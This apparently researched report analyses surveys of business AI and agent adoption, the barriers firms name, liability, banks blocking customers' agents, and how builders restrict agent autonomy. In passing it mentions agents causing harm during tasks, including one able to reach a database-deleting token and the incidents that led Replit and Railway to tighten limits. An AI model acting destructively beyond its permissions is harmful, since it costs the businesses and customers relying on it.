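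Allen thinks differences in samples and units of analysis probably explain much of the gap between the two American surveys. The Census Bureau's data suggest that their effect is limited, because weighting by employment closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, only 37% reported using AI in spring 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

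Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in who answers and what they count. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies, such as text generation and visual content creation, and counted a firm if it used any of them. An executive might tick "text generation" because a few employees draft emails with a chatbot. The people who answer the Census Bureau are typically not executives, and they may not know about such use or may not think it counts as the business using AI. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

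Low response rates add uncertainty. About 117,000 businesses answered the Census Bureau's extra questions, around 10% of those it asked. If AI users were twice as likely to reply as other firms, the true share of firms using AI would be about 10% instead of 18%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 31%.

The consultancy McKinsey's widely quoted figure of 88% comes from an online survey that paid its respondents. Yotzov and colleagues object that nobody can be sure such respondents are really executives, and cite research in which impostors made up more than 80% of some paid samples. They recruited American and British executives by telephone and did not pay them. They have an interest in defending their method, but it does deal with the problem of impostors.

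British figures vary just as much:

- In spring 2025, 16% of businesses with at least five employees used AI, according to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey for the UK technology ministry.
- The following winter, the figure was 41% of businesses that handle digitised data, according to the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026).
- That same winter, Yotzov and colleagues found 71%.
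- In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found 35% of businesses with at least ten employees.

Individual surveys show business use of AI rising, but putting these British figures from different surveys in date order would wrongly suggest that firms rushed to take up AI and many then dropped it. The ONS figure was about 12% in late 2023. In Canada, the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 6.1% to 19.2% in two years, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). In the United States, just over 21% of businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government working paper reported by TechInformed. By August, the share ranged from about a fifth of the smallest American firms to more than a third of the largest, according to a dashboard of Census data kept by Dror Poleg.

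### How many firms use agents

The ONS form has no separate option for agents, so a British retailer with a refund agent would probably tick "large language models", as would a shop whose owner uses a chatbot to write advertisements. The four-country survey of executives had no option for agents either. Statistics Canada lists "virtual agents or chat bots", which 28.2% of AI-using businesses had, but that category includes chatbots that only answer questions.

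DSIT found that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those used what DSIT called agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. The estimate is shaky because only 645 of the 3,500 businesses surveyed had adopted AI, so it rests on perhaps 45 firms. Some of those firms may not have used agents in the strict sense, since only 2% of AI users let the technology work with no human input or checking. The interviews also ended in May 2025, before coding agents spread rapidly.

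Private surveys find far wider use of agents, but they sample different people. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed business and technology leaders around the world, and Lichtenberg (2025) reported the results in Fortune. McKinsey's respondents came from 105 countries, according to AI Native Landscape, and Digital Applied (2026) reports their answers about agents. *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows* (Hemmadi, 2026) covers a survey of executives at large and growing software companies, which the investment firm Georgian ran with the research firm NewtonX.

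| Survey | Respondents | Use of agents |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT, February to May 2025 | 3,500 UK businesses | About 1% of all businesses |
| Harvard Business Review, July 2025 (Lichtenberg) | 603 business and technology leaders | 9% fully deployed, half piloting or exploring |
| McKinsey, published November 2025 (Digital Applied) | 1,993 respondents | 23% scaling agents somewhere in the firm, 39% experimenting |
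| Georgian and NewtonX, published May 2026 (Hemmadi) | Executives at Canadian software companies | 44% had adopted agents |

The Harvard Business Review survey puts agent use at 9% if pilots are excluded and 59% if they are included. The distinction matters for a company's exposure because a live agent paying 10,000 refunds a month can lose far more money than a pilot that drafts refunds for a clerk.

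An agent described as "fully deployed" may still not act alone. Only 6% of the leaders fully trusted agents to run core business processes. 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or less important work. Some of the supervised systems may not be agents in the strict sense.

No official survey gives a current share of firms that use agents. But about a fifth of American firms reported using AI in the Census Bureau's survey in mid-2026. Every firm with an agent uses AI, so if the respondents answered correctly, the share with agents was no higher than that. The share of workers whose employer has an agent could be considerably higher, because large firms use AI more.

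### What firms name as barriers

Surveys of barriers to AI use ask different groups of businesses. The Census Bureau asked businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months for their reasons. *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, by Maggie Smith, reports the answers from North Carolina. The state's adoption rates are within about a percentage point of the national rates, so its businesses' reasons are probably similar to those given nationwide.

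Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports reasons for not using AI only from firms that had considered it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, explains this restriction. Statistics Canada and the ONS asked a much broader range of businesses.

Three companies with services to sell have run surveys specifically about agents. The accounting and consulting firm EY commissioned a survey of American decision makers, which CIO Dive reported. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, surveyed business leaders, as TechInformed reported. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed people directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes. Deloitte asked about governance, meaning the rules and monitoring a company has for its agents. It did not ask about barriers, although people often quote the result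 as a barrier.

| Survey | Sponsor | Sample and date | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census, North Carolina results (Smith) | Government | Businesses not planning to use AI, November 2025 to February 2026 | Why the business does not plan to use AI | Not applicable 63%, lack of knowledge 22%, privacy or security 22%, cost 7% |
| Eurostat (AI Council at BCCI) | EU | Firms with at least ten staff that had considered AI, 2025 | Reasons for not using AI | Lack of expertise 70%, unclear legal consequences 54%, data protection 53%, not useful 18% |
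| Statistics Canada | Government | 9,251 businesses, April to May 2026 | Barriers that limit the use of AI | Cybersecurity or privacy 13%, cost 11% |
| ONS | Government | UK businesses with at least ten staff, June 2026 | What prevented or delayed adoption of AI | No barrier 41%, with expertise and cost the leading obstacles |
| DSIT | Government | 3,500 UK businesses, February to May 2025 | What prevents adoption of AI | No identified need, limited skills |
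| Harvard Business Review (Lichtenberg) | Workato and Amazon Web Services | 603 leaders, July 2025 | Main challenges to wider use of agents | Security and privacy 31%, output quality 23%, unready processes 22%, infrastructure 22% |
| EY (CIO Dive) | EY | 500 US decision makers, 2025 | Obstacles to adopting agents | Nearly nine in ten named one, including security, privacy, lack of regulation and gaps in company policy |
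| Upwork (TechInformed) | Upwork | Business leaders, 2026 | Barriers to adopting agents | Data privacy and security 44% |
| Deloitte | Deloitte | 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, published January 2026 | Whether governance of agents is mature | 21% said yes |

### Firms that see no use for AI

Firms without plans to use AI most often say that it doesn't apply to their business, when a survey offers that answer. Statistics Canada (2025) reports that 78.1% of such firms in Canada said in 2025 that AI was not relevant to what they sell, while 8.1% cited privacy and security. DSIT found that about half of all British businesses thought AI was not relevant to them.

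These percentages are smaller as shares of all firms. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 56.4% of businesses have no plans to use AI. If 63% of those say AI is not applicable, they make up about 36% of all businesses in the state. Another 12% or so have no plans and cite privacy or security as a reason.

Statistics Canada's 2026 figures are very similar to North Carolina's, with 40.0% of all businesses calling AI not relevant and 13.4% naming cybersecurity or privacy. North Carolina's agency named lack of relevance as the bigger barrier. Statistics Canada announced that cybersecurity or privacy was the most likely barrier, because it reported relevance separately and did not count it as a barrier.

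Firms may also choose "not applicable" for different reasons. The owner of a plumbing business may have tried an agent for bookings and found that it saved no time, or may never have heard of one. The Census answers don't distinguish between these cases. Some respondents evidently had little basis for an answer, since 22% chose lack of knowledge about AI. In DSIT's interviews, firms without plans to use AI often thought they might use it later, once it was better established.

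Eurostat's figures on barriers to AI are easy to misread because they cover only firms that considered using AI but didn't. Out of every 1,000 EU firms within the survey's scope, about 200 used AI in 2025 and another 111 had considered it without using it. Of those 111, about 78 lacked expertise, 60 were unsure of the legal consequences and 20 thought AI was not useful. The remaining 690 or so firms had never considered AI. Many of them might have said it was not applicable, but the survey doesn't give their reasons.

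In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute (2026) concludes that most companies understand AI could be useful, because only 2.09% of medium-sized firms said it was not. She overlooks that the other 97.91% include firms that had no chance to give that answer.

Most firms that see no use for AI have probably never considered who would pay for an agent's mistakes. Their answers are a good guide to why AI in general spreads slowly among small businesses, but they are little help in judging whether liability deters a retailer that already wants an agent.

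### Whether sponsors explain the focus on security

Security or privacy ranks first among barriers in the surveys about agents that publish a ranking, but the sponsors' interests are a reason for caution. According to Lichtenberg, many organisations are responding to the concerns in the Harvard Business Review survey with "enterprise orchestration", or connecting systems and data in a controlled way. Workato, one of the survey's sponsors, sells an automation platform for this kind of work.

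But a government survey found much the same among larger firms, so sponsorship can't be the whole explanation. Among Canadian businesses with at least 100 employees, 30.0% named cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier and 21.3% called AI irrelevant. Among those with one to four employees, 11.6% named cybersecurity or privacy and 41.4% called AI irrelevant. The 30.0% is close to the 31% in the Harvard Business Review survey, though partly by coincidence, since one survey covers all AI and the other covers agents. Technology leaders at sizeable companies would probably rank security near the top whoever paid for the survey.

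A survey's sponsor has more influence over which questions are asked and who answers them. Deloitte surveyed only people who work on AI programmes, so it was unlikely to find many firms with no use for AI. If a list of obstacles leaves out "we don't need it", some other obstacle will always look like the main one. WitnessAI's survey asked about the cost of incidents, so it was bound to draw attention to them.

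Small changes in wording also change survey results. TechInformed reports from Upwork's research that data privacy and security is a barrier for 44% of respondents, but "data security and compliance", which seems to be nearly the same worry, tops another list with 27%. In EY's survey, more than 60% of leaders agreed that employees' fear of replacement would hold agents back. People tend to agree with a statement more readily than they choose the same item from a list, so the 60% does not show that this fear matters more than security.

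The most common barriers are not necessarily the most significant. DSIT asked businesses how significant each barrier they faced was. Of the businesses that named ethical concerns, 80% called them significant, the highest share for any barrier, followed by high costs at 76% and unclear regulation at 72%. None of these three was among the two most common barriers. In one of the few official findings about agents, DSIT also found that businesses were more likely to face significant barriers with agents (32%) than with text generation and similar tools (18%).

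Deloitte's 21% figure concerns governance. Most of the organisations in its survey lacked clear limits on what agents may decide, monitoring of their behaviour or full records of their actions. Yet 74% of respondents expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027. Weak governance makes losses more likely, but these companies evidently did not expect it to stop them from using agents.

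### Where legal liability and bias rank

Liability for what an agent does is not among the leading answers in these surveys. The nearest is Eurostat's "lack of clarity about the legal consequences", which came second among firms that had considered AI, well ahead of cost, which AI World puts at 38.4%. Among all large firms in the EU, 8.12% named unclear legal consequences, compared with 9.31% for data protection and 10.32% for expertise. Data protection is partly a legal worry too, since a breach can lead to fines, but its figure cannot be added to the one for legal consequences because a firm could choose both.

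British firms rarely named regulation as a barrier in the ONS survey. The contrast with Eurostat's results may reflect differences between British and EU law, but it could also arise because the two surveys covered different kinds of firms. The ONS question covered many firms that were already using AI without trouble, whereas Eurostat's respondents had all considered AI and were not using it.

Firms that cite "regulation" as a barrier can also mean opposite things. Some think the rules are too strict, others cannot work out what the rules are, and the decision makers in EY's survey named a *lack* of regulation as an obstacle. A law that set out who pays when an agent causes harm might reassure the EY respondents but add to the complaints of firms that already find the rules too strict. Grouping all these answers as "regulatory concerns" therefore doesn't show which legal change would increase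 adoption.

Bias ranks near the bottom of the barriers firms report. The Census Bureau included it as a possible answer in its first set of extra questions on AI, about two years before the latest set. In New Hampshire, 2.2% of businesses with no plans to use AI chose bias, compared with 5% for privacy or security and 85.8% for "not applicable", according to Manchester Ink Link. Even among the 14.2% that did not answer "not applicable", at most about 15% can have chosen bias.

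Other surveys let firms choose "ethical" concerns but not bias specifically, and about 3.4% of medium-sized and large EU firms chose that answer. It is a poor measure of concern about bias, because when businesses told DSIT's interviewers about the wider risks of AI, their ethical concerns were often about losing human contact and jobs.

The low ranking of bias among barriers suggests that fear of it keeps few firms from using AI in general, but is weak evidence that bias does little harm. Few of the firms without AI were about to buy a tool for screening applicants, so most had no reason to think about discrimination. Employers may also not notice bias in the tools they have, and rejected applicants bear much of the harm. These surveys have no separate figures for the minority of firms that want an agent to make hiring or lending decisions.

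Firms that report more barriers do not necessarily use AI less. In Canada, the rate of AI use ranged from 4.5% in agriculture, forestry and fishing to 42.3% in information and cultural industries, which were also the most likely to name security or privacy (30.9%), cost (23.6%) and regulation (21.9%) as barriers. A company may discover legal and security problems only after it starts using AI, and then keep using it. In DSIT's interviews, most businesses said that concerns about trusting AI had not prevented or delayed their use of it.

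## Whether legal and financial risk slows adoption

Firms can name barriers in a survey without giving anything up, and the Canadian industry that most often named security, cost and regulation as barriers also used AI the most. Decisions to block, restrict or cancel an agent are better evidence of what slows adoption, because they mean giving up benefits the agent might have brought.

The case that legal and financial risk slows adoption rests on three premises:

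1. Firms see that an agent's actions could cost them money or take them to court.
2. They cannot price that exposure, insure it or pass it to someone else.
3. They therefore delay or restrict agents that they would otherwise use.

Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could hinder the use of agents. Their warning concerns a possible law, so it doesn't explain what firms do now.

Some firms clearly see the legal and financial risk of AI agents. Developers have written contracts that leave most of it with their customers, and insurers have written exclusions into their policies. The businesses that deploy agents are less consistent. Some keep them away from customers and live systems, but PocketOS left its agent able to read a file containing a token that could delete the company's database.

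Insurance and developers' contracts cover little of the risk from AI agents, but firms can price some of it themselves. A retailer, for example, can estimate the cost of ordinary refund errors from its own logs. Companies also take many risks that nobody will insure, such as opening a shop that may fail. They can also reduce their exposure without an insurer, for example by capping an agent's refunds at $16,000 a day. If most firms do this, the risk will limit what agents are allowed to do without much reducing the number of firms that use them.

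### Measuring Agents in Production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how firms restrict their agents. Between April and November 2025, the team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed the builders of 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in pilots. It also surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the responses of the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so the results rest on fewer than 86 answers.

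| Finding about deployed agents | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Runs fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 |
| Mainly serves the firm's own employees | 52% | 67 |
| Relies on people to check its output | 74% | 31 |
| Technical performance is the top challenge | 38% | 29 |
| Compliance and user trust are the top challenge | 17% | 29 |
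| Transparency and governance are the top challenge | 3% | 29 |

In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the builders limited the agent by setting the order of its work in advance. One agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each part but cannot change the plan. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. An agent that investigates faults in live systems, for example, writes a bug report and leaves the repair to an engineer. Three teams ran agents in test environments, and only one let its agent explore freely, inside a sealed environment with automatic checks.

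The teams mostly gave engineering reasons for limiting the number of steps: the problem was difficult, the agent's plans were unpredictable and each step took time. But they also considered who an error would harm. Several released agents to employees first, because mistakes inside the company do less damage and someone is on hand to correct them. Customer-facing agents had especially tight restrictions, including required approval at critical steps.

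The ranking of challenges is weak evidence that liability hardly matters. Only 29 people answered, and the 3% for governance is one person. Eleven people put technical performance first, five chose compliance, and the other 12 chose data quality or the work of integrating and testing the system. With so few answers, the true share of builders who would put governance first could plausibly be as high as 18%. The governance category also combined liability with bias and how well people can understand the agent's decisions, so there is no figure for liability alone.

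The choice of respondents matters even more. Most of those who gave their role were technical staff, and all 29 had an agent in use or close to it. Suppose a company's lawyers stop 30 of 100 proposed agents, and its engineers then struggle to make the other 70 reliable. A survey of the people who built those 70 would find that reliability was the main problem, and would not count the 30 that the lawyers stopped.

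Undeployed systems tended to run for more steps than deployed ones. This fits the researchers' view that teams cut autonomy before release, but the researchers compared different systems rather than following the same ones over time. Some of the prototypes were also research projects not intended for customers.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their own networks and events, and their interviews were concentrated in the Americas. They caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The results are also a year old, and the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since outperformed.

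More recent evidence shows agents running for longer at the most advanced firms. *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, by the technology research and advisory company Forrester, describes agents that run for hours, days or even months, including a software workflow at OpenAI that has needed little intervention. In the same report, three-quarters of leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority of enterprises have them in meaningful production beyond simple chatbots. Forrester does not count steps, so its findings cannot show whether the typical limit has risen above ten.

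### Banks that block their customers' agents

In October 2026, some of the largest American banks moved to keep outside agents from acting in customers' accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citigroup does not let these agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still give certain services read-only access. JPMorgan Chase said on its results call that it would block agents until its own protective tools were ready, and warned of thousands of "rogue agents". *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that banks were also finding and removing agents already operating in accounts.

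Bank of America gave the clearest legal reason for restricting agents. It is limiting their access while it develops protocols to establish who is liable for the payments they authorise, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. This broadly fits the argument that uncertainty about liability slows adoption.

At an industry conference in June, two speakers warned that banks had not designed their fraud and identity checks to handle software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

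Banks also have a commercial motive. The national average interest rate on US checking accounts is 0.1%, so a customer with $10,000 earns about $10 a year. An agent could move the money to an account paying between 3.3% and 5%, which would earn $330 to $500. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, which found that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. An agent that works as its owner wants could therefore cost a bank more than one that makes mistakes. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, a consultant says banks could also lose touch with customers who do their banking through an agent.

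Both motives, avoiding liability and keeping deposits, fit what the banks have done so far. Read-only access, for instance, neither drains deposits nor creates disputed payments. If the law settled who pays for an agent's mistakes, a bank worried only about liability could let agents in, while one worried about deposits would still want to keep them out. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, writes that some of the blocking banks are helping to design an official access route for Meta, whose Muse assistant launched in September. This suggests that they want to control agents' access more than to end it.

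Banks may be able to pass some losses on to customers. A US rule called Regulation E limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic payments, but Beliūnas warns that customers who share a password with an agent may have to bear the loss themselves. Regulators may not accept this. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting liability to customers who let agents into their accounts. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the growing use of agents to test consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits. If banks can no longer pass these losses on, they will have a stronger legal reason to keep agents out of accounts.

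The blocks apply to agents that customers bring, while banks are adopting agents of their own. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* reports a survey in which 18% of banking leaders said their bank was actively deploying agents and another 33% said it was running pilots. Banks have concentrated on internal uses, where they can choose an agent's permissions and read its logs. They can't do either with a third party's agent that logs in with a customer's password. Similarly, Amazon has fought to keep Perplexity's shopping agent off its site while selling its own agents.

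There is less evidence of payment firms turning AI agents away in Asia-Pacific. The Emerging Payments Association Asia has pointed out the lack of an agreed liability standard, a reported barrier to adoption, but this doesn't show that any firm there has turned an agent away.

### Cancelled projects

In June 2025, the research and advisory company Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. That deadline is more than a year away, but journalists and vendors often quote the figure as if the cancellations had already happened.

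According to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), an analyst at Gartner Japan repeated in August 2026 the firm's prediction that 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027. The analyst again cited rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls, and added a newer concern that vendors are replacing fixed fees with charges based on use, which can make bills unexpectedly high. The article gives no count of projects cancelled so far.

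Of Gartner's reasons for cancellations, only risk controls has much to do with legal and financial exposure, and Gartner did not estimate how many cancellations each reason would cause. Part of its reasoning is also out of date, because it argued that the models of mid-2025 could not pursue complex business goals on their own, and models have improved greatly since. Its other objections depend less on the models. It said that many projects did not need an agent, and that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. We cannot tell whether a company fears agents from its decision to cancel a relabelled chatbot.

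Adoption could be rapid even if the forecast is accurate. A company that starts ten projects and cancels four still ends up with six agents, more than a cautious company that starts two and keeps both.

Other reports also link abandoned projects to cost and unclear goals. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Gartner* reports a prediction that by 2028, 70% of enterprises will abandon agent systems built for them by a vendor's engineers, mainly because costs rise quickly and the companies cannot develop the systems further themselves. *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* (Hale, 2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals, though this figure covers all kinds of AI, not just agents.

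Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discovered only after an incident. This too is a forecast, and the 40% includes both companies that would keep using the agents with less autonomy and companies that would stop using them.

The best-documented incidents led to tighter limits, such as Replit's separate test databases and Railway's delay on deletions. Both suppliers earn money from customers who use agents, so they had more reason to keep supporting agents than an ordinary business would have to keep using them.

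### Rival explanations

Firms may be slow to adopt AI agents for reasons that have little to do with legal risk. The possible explanations predict somewhat different conduct, so they can be compared.

| Explanation | What firms would do if it were the main brake | What some firms have done |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Use agents internally but hold them back where errors could harm outsiders | Banks have blocked customers' agents while testing their own |
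| Unreliable results | Restrict agents even where nobody outside could sue | Some teams let internal agents write reports but not make repairs |
| Poor integration with old systems | Get agents working in trials, then struggle to connect them to live records | Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to limit what the agent did or where they used it |
| Weak returns | Leave harmless agents in pilots because they save too little | Forrester finds many companies unable to justify production beyond narrow savings |
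| No suitable task | Never start a project | More than half of businesses in North Carolina have no plans to use AI |

Unreliability is the explanation for slow adoption with the broadest support. It explains better than fear of lawsuits why teams restrict even agents that only their own engineers use. Customers' experience is consistent with the builders' ranking. In a Gartner (2025) survey of marketing technology leaders, 45% of those with agents in pilots or production said that vendors' agents had not delivered the promised business performance. However, unreliability is also a financial risk, because an agent that breaks a live system costs the company money even if nobody sues. Companies that limit agents to read-only access are therefore partly protecting themselves against financial loss.

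In the same survey, half of the leaders said their organisations lacked the technical systems and data that agents need. Old systems can also raise legal problems. In Pan and colleagues' study, five teams had trouble fitting agents into existing security and compliance requirements. A retailer whose 20-year-old stock system has a single login with full access may be able to connect an agent in an afternoon but have no way to limit what the agent can do in the system.

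*Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) reports that only 3% of organisations say they have met their goals for productivity and savings from AI. The figure covers all AI, not just agents, and a company can miss its goal without having a reason to stop. A company that hoped to cut its costs by 30% and cut them by 20% would probably keep the system.

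Legal risk can also reduce returns. Forrester describes a "trust tax", the cost of recording every autonomous action so that the company can defend it to an auditor, and considers that cost too high at present. If an agent saves $3 on each task but recording and auditing the task costs $2, the company loses two-thirds of the benefit. If it then cancelled the project, its accountants would blame poor returns, although managing legal risk had consumed most of the savings.

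Many small firms have never considered using an agent, and the best explanation is that they have no suitable task for one. That cannot explain why banks blocked agents, because their customers were already using them for a task. Liability and the threat to deposits explain those blocks much better.

### How unreliability and liability interact

An engineer may say an agent is too unreliable to release, while a lawyer at the same company says it creates too much liability. They may be describing the same problem, because expected loss depends on both the chance of an error and its cost.

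Suppose the retailer considers letting its agent answer customers' questions about product safety. Each answer would save $3 of a clerk's time. The agent gets 0.5% of answers wrong, and wrong answers cost an average of $2,000 each because a few lead to fires and injuries. The expected loss of $10 per answer exceeds the $3 saving, so the retailer keeps the clerks.

The retailer would adopt the agent if the error rate fell below 0.15% or the average cost of an error fell below $600, because either change would bring the expected loss below $3. If compensation and legal fees make up $1,900 of the current $2,000 average, liability alone is enough to prevent adoption, since the expected loss without it would be only 50 cents. But a more reliable agent would also make adoption worthwhile, with no change in the law.

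For refunds, by contrast, a 0.5% error rate on $40 payments costs an average of 20 cents per refund, against the same $3 saving. A customer who is paid twice has nothing to sue over, so a change in liability law would hardly affect the decision to use an agent. Legal risk should therefore slow adoption most in work where errors seriously harm other people, such as lending, hiring or safety advice, and have little effect on adoption for internal reports.

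Financial firms face strict rules and handle other people's money, yet finance was one of the most common fields among the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey, at 44%. This seems to count against the prediction that legal risk keeps agents out. However, respondents could choose several fields, and four of the researchers work for a bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, so the sample may contain more finance than usual. The agents' permissions also matter more than their field. A bank can use hundreds of agents to summarise documents for staff without allowing any of them to approve a loan.

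### Why adoption can rise while autonomy stays limited

Adoption, meaning the number of firms that use agents or the number of agents they use, can grow without any agent becoming more autonomous. For example, a retailer with one agent could add nine others for work such as tracking parcels and counting stock, without letting any of them take more than ten steps before a person checks its work.

Restricted agents can still be worth using. Among builders of deployed agents, 80% cited higher productivity as a reason for using them. Pan and colleagues' interviewees said giving a task to an agent that took five minutes was still more than ten times faster than assigning it to a colleague, who might have more urgent work. Having a person check the result uses up only some of the time saved. Restricted agents can also reach many people, and nine of the 35 builders who reported user numbers had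 systems serving between tens of thousands and more than a million people a day.

Even without legal risk, firms have a reason to keep an agent's runs short, because the chance of a mistake grows with every step. A check after ten steps also stops an early mistake from affecting the steps that follow. Legal risk gives firms more reason to make that check when the agent's next step would send money or a decision to someone outside the company.

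Most of the evidence shows firms restricting agents, and a firm that restricts an agent is still using it. This weakens the premise that firms delay or restrict agents "that they would otherwise use". The banks' blocks are the clearest exception, because a customer's agent cannot work at all if it cannot log in.

Limiting agents' autonomy does not necessarily keep a company's total exposure low. If the retailer's ten agents run on one model, a fault in that model can affect all of them in the same week, even though none has become more autonomous.

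### Firms that deploy faster than their controls

Legal and financial risks don't seem to be holding many companies back. Most of Deloitte's respondents expected to use agents despite weak governance. Forrester reports that more than half of enterprises suffer from agents spreading without coordination, even after adopting the risk management framework published by NIST, the US standards institute. Forrester argues that a policy document cannot control software that acts by itself. The Gartner Japan analyst quoted by DIGITAL X compares agents to a car whose engine and accelerator have developed faster than its steering and brakes.

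Gartner blames some of these failures on organisations treating agents as either "locked down or fully trusted", as its analyst Shiva Varma says in ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail*. If a company fully trusts an agent because locking it down made it useless, its need for the agent has outweighed its caution.

Fear of moving too slowly also pushes firms to deploy AI agents. In November 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that two AI-related risks had entered its top five emerging risks for companies: a miscalculated AI strategy and displacement by competitors that use AI. A retailer that expects a rival to halve customer-service costs with AI may accept a legal risk it would otherwise avoid.

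A company may adopt agents quickly despite the legal and financial risk for several reasons. It may not have noticed the risk, especially if staff brought in agents without approval. It may have compared the likely loss with the savings and reasonably decided to go ahead. Or the manager who gets the credit for a quick launch may not be the one whose budget would pay for a lawsuit. Only in the second case has the company judged the risk acceptable. In the other two, the risk may be slowing adoption less than it should.

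Companies may be slow to correct the mistake through experience, because an agent with a rare but serious fault can run for years without causing a loss. Managers may take those years as proof that the agent is safe and widen its permissions, which makes the eventual loss larger.
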